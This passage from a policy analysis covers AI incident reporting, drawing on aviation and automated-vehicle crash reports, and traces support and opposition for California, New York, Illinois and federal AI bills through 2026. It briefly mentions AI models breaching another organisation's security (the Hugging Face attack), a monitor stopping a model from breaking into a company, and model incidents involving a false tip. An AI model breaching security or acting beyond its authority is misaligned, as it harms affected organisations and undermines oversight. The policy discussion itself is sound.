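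A method that takes less work is to estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two independent sources. Suppose that in year 2 the developer found 75 incidents in its logs and outsiders noticed 40, with 15 on both lists, so 100 distinct incidents were known. The developer found 15 of the outsiders' 40, or 37.5%. If its 75 incidents were also 37.5% of all incidents, there were 200 in total. This estimate is too low if the incidents outsiders notice are also easier for the developer to find, as is probably true of dramatic incidents.

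The definition of an incident has to stay the same in both years, and the measure of use has to fit the system. For the hiring tool, that measure could be the number of applications scored. For AI agents, hours of operation may work better than number of tasks, since a task may take anywhere from a minute to a day.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

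In the first batch of data, which ran to May 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance, but this does not show that its system was the most dangerous. Tesla had a very large number of equipped cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers about both problems. It did not collect the miles driven with each system, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

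Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can divide its crashes by miles and compare the result with human drivers. They have to correct for differences in reporting. Waymo must report many minor collisions, but NHTSA estimates that people don't report to the police about 60% of crashes that only damage property, or about a third of those that injure someone. A comparison of all recorded crashes would therefore make the driverless cars look worse than they are. Comparisons of serious crashes are more reliable, because few of those go unrecorded.

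By mid-2025 NHTSA had amended the order three times. The third amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. It also removed the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle, and set a $1,000 damage threshold for minor driverless crashes. These changes saved companies work, but they also lowered the number of reported crashes without making cars safer. Comparing the years before and after therefore requires excluding the older crashes that would no longer qualify.

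Some reports have contributed to repairs. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after learning, partly through the order, of cars that had hit gates, chains and other barriers. Waymo changed its software and a year later formally recalled 1,212 vehicles. Waymo knew about its own collisions and might have fixed the fault anyway, but the reports allowed the agency to check. Because the order applied to the whole country at once, researchers cannot measure its effect on crashes by comparing states with and without it.

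A company can also leave the most important fact out of its report. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's report to NHTSA omitted the dragging, the part that revealed a fault in the software. Cruise later changed that software in 950 cars, paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. NHTSA could discover the omission because there was video and the victim survived, whereas an AI developer's logs may be the only record of what an agent did.

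### Candour and accountability

People report more freely when their reports can't be used against them, but the same protection can keep the facts from victims and courts. Aviation and public disclosure laws handle this conflict differently.

In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes and has no power to punish anyone. Federal law keeps the board's own reports out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to fear that its conclusions will decide a case against them. The best argument for separating investigation from punishment is that the person who made a mistake often knows things nobody else could find out. A pilot may be the only one who knows that she misread a chart, and if she were punished for it, her colleagues would learn to keep quiet.

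Aviation's strongest confidentiality protections cover mistakes that ended safely. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes the evidence, lawyers may use its investigators' factual findings, and families can sue. The FAA can separately suspend a pilot's licence.

Public disclosure lets victims protect themselves or seek compensation, customers avoid a careless company, and journalists find out whether officials acted. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study which found that publishing restaurants' hygiene ratings raised inspection scores and reduced food-borne illness. Confidential reports, by contrast, can hide inaction. The hospitals investigated few of their harm events, and outsiders learned this only because the inspector general checked.

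The case for confidentiality is weaker in AI than in aviation. Pilots have a strong reason to want hazards fixed because they are on board the plane, whereas a vendor suffers little when its software wrongly rejects an applicant. The FAA waives one person's fine or suspension, but a safe harbour for a developer might affect the claims of thousands of victims. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among 10,000 reports a month, but a frontier AI developer would be harder to hide because there are only a few of them.

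AI legislators could still borrow aviation's distinction between events that ended safely and events that hurt someone. If a monitor stops a frontier model before it breaks into a real company, there is no victim, so a confidential report with no penalty would do outsiders little harm and could warn other developers. The FAA's conditions would also work for AI, so deliberate violations, repeat offenders and late reports would get no waiver. A regulator would need to know how many near misses each developer had, which is a reason to keep the company's name on the copy that officials see.

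Suppose instead that an update to the hiring tool wrongly rejects 300 applicants because they took career breaks. A regulator could reduce the vendor's fine for a prompt and honest report. But the vendor should still have to tell the applicants and have the employer reconsider them, and the applicants should keep their right to sue. Otherwise the safe harbour would protect the vendor by denying them a remedy. These obligations might make the vendor less willing to report, so legislators would have to make the penalty for concealment clearly worse than the consequences of reporting.

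### Where the chain breaks for AI

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find gaps at every stage of AI reporting and say that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk. The first difficulty is detecting incidents. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers may never notice some widely spread harms, such as small errors that affect many people in different places. More sensitive monitors would catch more incidents but also produce more false alarms for staff to check, and the logs these monitors need may contain users' private information.

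Aviation has long collected reports of near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also point out that there is no settled way to count a recurring failure. If one faulty model gives 10,000 people the same bad advice, that could be one incident or 10,000. Switching between these methods would make the problem seem much larger or smaller.

The forms that companies fill in differ too. The European Commission's draft asks for the date on which an incident ended, but doesn't specify whether that is when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. It asks mainly about harm to users, whereas the OECD's framework also covers other people. That matters for the hiring tool, because the employer is the user but the harm falls on applicants. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common template and guidelines for monitoring, which would make reports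 easier to compare, but they don't specify how much analysis a first report should contain.

The last step, fixing the problem, can be faster for AI. A hospital that learns from a mistake has to retrain its staff, but a developer can update a model that it hosts for all its customers within hours. Somebody must also have the authority to require a repair. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing regulators may already have this authority, so a reporting system doesn't always need a new AI law. An employment regulator, for example, could act on a report about the hiring tool.

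Official records don't yet cover enough time to show whether AI incident reports lead to repairs. California's first annual summary is not due until January 2027, and most of the EU's high-risk rules have not taken effect. If the California summary gives only the number of incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether a higher number the following year is good or bad. The state could avoid this by also publishing how much people used the models, how each incident was discovered and how many reports led to a change, in ranges wide enough to protect companies' secrets.

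## Who has supported and opposed these measures

Since 2024, legislators have written several of these measures into bills, and groups in both camps have had to decide whether to support them. Those decisions are better evidence of whether the camps agree than policy papers are, because a bill specifies which companies it covers and what they could lose.

### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The version that an Assembly committee considered in mid-2024 would have created a fee-funded Frontier Model Division to accredit auditors, write guidance and publish anonymised incident reports. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident and, from 2028, would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that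 posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

The existential-risk camp led the campaign for the bill. One sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The California Assembly committee listed 39 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and small technology companies, but also the service workers' union SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which campaign against surveillance, would support the bill only if it was amended. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League were not on the list.

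The sponsors of SB 1047 sought support beyond their usual allies. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support the bill without finding extinction scenarios plausible, since AI might also help hackers take down critical infrastructure. The sponsors had some success. *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress*, a letter that praised Governor Gavin Newsom's record on women's rights, asked him to sign SB 1047 along with a bill requiring developers to publish information about their training data.

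Senior researchers including Bengio and Hinton called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it required no licence, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also backed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), although OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener dropped the new division and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, the company wrote that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

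Most organised opposition came from business. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (2024) asked for a national approach, and the chamber's coalition told the Assembly committee that the state should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The coalition also worried about startups. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, called some requirements technically infeasible in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) found that opponents focused on the testing requirements and the cost of compliance, while Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the whistleblower protections.

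Some politicians and academics thought the bill premature. According to CalChamber (2024), its critics included Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and AI researchers at seven University of California campuses. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, attacked it in Fortune. According to Fortune (2024), Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism as "EA just doing EA things".

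The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", as JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported his other main objection, that the bill did not consider whether a system was working in a high-risk setting or making critical decisions. This objection resembled an argument from the ethics camp.

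A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and ignores the setting in which they are used. SB 1047's scope therefore probably mattered less to him than the duties it imposed. Supporters thought those duties were light, and thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* summed up most of them as having a policy, publishing it and following it. But SB 1047 also banned the release of dangerous models and required audits, and SB 53 does neither.

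### The California Report and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for advice on governing generative AI. They published the California Report in June 2025. Its approach, "trust but verify", relies on companies' expertise but gives outsiders ways to check the companies' claims. The report recommended protection for whistleblowers, safe harbours for outside evaluators, published safety practices, and a system for reporting harm. It justified outside checks partly by citing tobacco and oil companies, which had misrepresented what they knew about the risks of their products.

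The report is the best example of people from both camps working on one document. Deborah Raji, whose work on audits has been important to the ethics camp, helped write it. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, reviewed a draft, as did Bengio and Helen Toner. But they all took part as individuals, and reviewing a draft doesn't imply agreement with it. The report also took no position on any bill, so nobody had to accept a particular penalty or threshold. It left out AI's effects on work and the environmental costs of data centres, two major concerns of the ethics camp.

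### SB 53: a wider coalition and a weaker bill

In July 2025, Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations, adding duties to publish safety plans and report incidents (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 six weeks earlier, in May (California Legislature, 2025), when it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, so that vote does not show agreement on the added duties. The Assembly passed the expanded bill 45–7 in September.

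The bill had a much wider coalition than SB 1047. The California Assembly committee listed more than 50 supporters, including the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative from one camp, and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on AI in employment, housing and health care, from the other. The California Federation of Labor Unions and several children's and privacy groups also supported it. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted amendments to SB 1047, fully supported this bill. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League were again not on the list, though national organisations often don't register on state bills.

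Bargaining, as well as shared aims, may have helped build the coalition. The bill created a 14-member group to plan the public computing cluster and reserved three seats for labour organisations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. Those seats could have given these groups a reason to support the bill even if they cared little about catastrophic risk.

Wiener also made concessions to opponents. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

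The committee's analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes, so some supporters may have registered their support when the bill still included audits. The list is good evidence that both camps would support compulsory disclosure and incident reporting, but it doesn't show that they were content with removing the audits.

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. It contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. Anthropic already published its safety policies, so the law would require little change from it, but would expose it to penalties if it broke them.

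The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations, and this time they also objected to the whistleblower section. They complained that the bill relied too heavily on a developer's size and missed small companies that could build dangerous models. In 2024 the chamber's coalition had complained about the burden on startups, and a law could satisfy both complaints only by requiring very little of every developer.

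### New York and Illinois

When the California Report appeared, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills to require annual third-party audits of frontier developers. New York later dropped this requirement, while Illinois kept it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version she signed, while asking for a federal law. Others in the industry remained opposed. A political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress.

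Ziosi and colleagues describe both states' laws as inspired by SB 53. Illinois legislators went further by requiring an audit, but they let developers choose the auditor, which made the requirement easier for companies to accept. A separate Illinois law, in force since January 2026, already banned employers from using AI that discriminates in hiring, one of the ethics camp's main concerns. Both camps can therefore make progress in the same state without supporting each other's bills.

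### SB 813 and the price of voluntary audits

California's SB 813 instead relied on incentives to get developers to seek outside assessment voluntarily. In earlier drafts, the state would have approved private organisations to certify developers, and a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if someone sued over harm from its AI. Certifiers would have had to set a standard that courts could take seriously.

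The objection to this incentive is that it would make people harmed by AI less likely to receive compensation. A certifier that competes for developers' business may also be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat were, and its certificates would then deserve little weight in court. The law that Newsom signed in September 2026 concentrates on developing standards for the verification organisations, and it is easier to agree on who may call themselves an auditor than on what a developer should gain from passing an audit.

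### Companies that changed their minds

By June 2026, some AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were asking for rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported that they considered his improvised restrictions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. The executives were partly asking for certainty, since companies can plan around a published law more easily than around unpredictable decisions about who may use a model.

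OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it. The Hugging Face attack in July had not triggered the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

OpenAI asked for a narrow change to SB 53. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack but probably exclude Anthropic's visa application and false tip incidents, because neither model stole anything.

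In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for developers to slow down the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In late November, he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic had already begun working with evaluators inside the company.

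Microsoft also moved towards supporting regulation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that the company had recommended legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, government evaluation of advanced models and a stronger capacity to respond to incidents.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He had already told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that someone had orchestrated the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which helped start the September debate (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception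 for the plan outside Anthropic.

Critics of Amodei usually use this phrase loosely. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) describes their suspicion that the companies want rules that protect their market position and keep out competitors.

This charge is weak against the disclosure and audit laws that states have passed. The heaviest duties in those laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a startup pays little or nothing until it is large. The charge is stronger against rules that decide who may train the next model, though their effect depends on the details. A waiting period that applies only to the most advanced developer would help its rivals catch up, while a limit on everyone could preserve its lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic's strategy of raising standards by example works better if it is the leading company, so its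 principles and its commercial interests are hard to separate.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more persuasive objection. Although he agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. His argument supports public control over evaluators and the pace of development, but is no reason to reject audits or reporting.

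The administration has been less consistent than Sacks's remarks suggest. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the executives' September warnings met political resistance in Washington. Yet Amodei says a White House accord on advanced AI later recommended steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside companies, and the administration's task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Officials seem more willing to make demands of companies directly than to accept a law that would also bind the next administration.

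### A federal law in exchange for state laws

The main bipartisan proposal in Congress, the draft Great American AI Act, would combine some of these measures with a limit on state law. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments before introducing it formally, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), and had not introduced it by December. The US Senate had rejected an earlier limit on state law in July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

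The 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, making them harder for a future administration to close (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

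Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the bipartisan draft, which would preempt state AI laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). These critics had different concerns, but all of them could lose state protections before knowing whether the federal ones worked.

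The override would probably suspend much of the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. Its effect on the hiring tool is less clear. New York City's bias audits might survive because they regulate how employers use software, but a state law requiring the vendor to test for bias while building the software might not. The draft would do little to replace such a law, because it leaves most companies that use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

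### People who want much more

Some campaigners want dangerous AI systems banned and think that gathering information about them is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason, it would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a ban would still need expert staff to recognise the precursors and tests to detect them. The bill's sponsors disagree with Amodei mainly about what the government should do once it has the information.

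California's proposed ASSURE Act falls between these positions. Besides assigning evaluators to developers, it would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. A companion bill from Senator Josh Becker would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, safety and serving customers. The office could then limit how much computing power developers use for frontier research. Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsor both bills.

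### Where support stops

Support for the four measures weakens when a bill could stop a company from doing something. The table shows how the duties on frontier developers have changed.

| Bill | Outside audit | Deadline for incident reports | If a model seems too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, committee version | From 2028 | 72 hours | The developer may not release it |
| SB 53 | Removed before passage | 15 days | The developer applies its own safety plan |
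| RAISE Act, final version | None | 72 hours | The developer applies its own safety plan |
| Illinois act | Every year | 72 hours | The developer applies its own safety plan |
| ASSURE Act, proposed | Evaluators assigned by the state | 24 hours | The state may suspend training, use or release |

Incident reporting stayed in every bill, though legislators narrowed the definition of an incident. Of the laws passed so far, only the one in Illinois kept compulsory audits. None of the enacted state laws covered here lets officials block a release because a model did badly on a test. Companies have been more willing to accept a duty to publish their own rules than to accept rules written by others.

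All the bills in the table also cover frontier models, so they don't show whether the existential-risk camp would spend its own money and influence on audits of hiring software. In December's new session, Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced a bill to protect workers' data, separate from the two bills on frontier AI. If the groups behind those two bills also campaigned for Ward's, that would be better evidence of an alliance than anything in the record so far.

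The two camps have mostly supported these measures separately. SB 1047 was largely a project of the existential-risk camp, with help from unions and community groups. SB 53 comes closest to an alliance, because organisations from both camps publicly supported the same text and some of them gained seats on a public body through it. But the agreement covered only disclosure and reporting by a few large developers, and the audits were still dropped. Both camps opposed the Great American AI Act.
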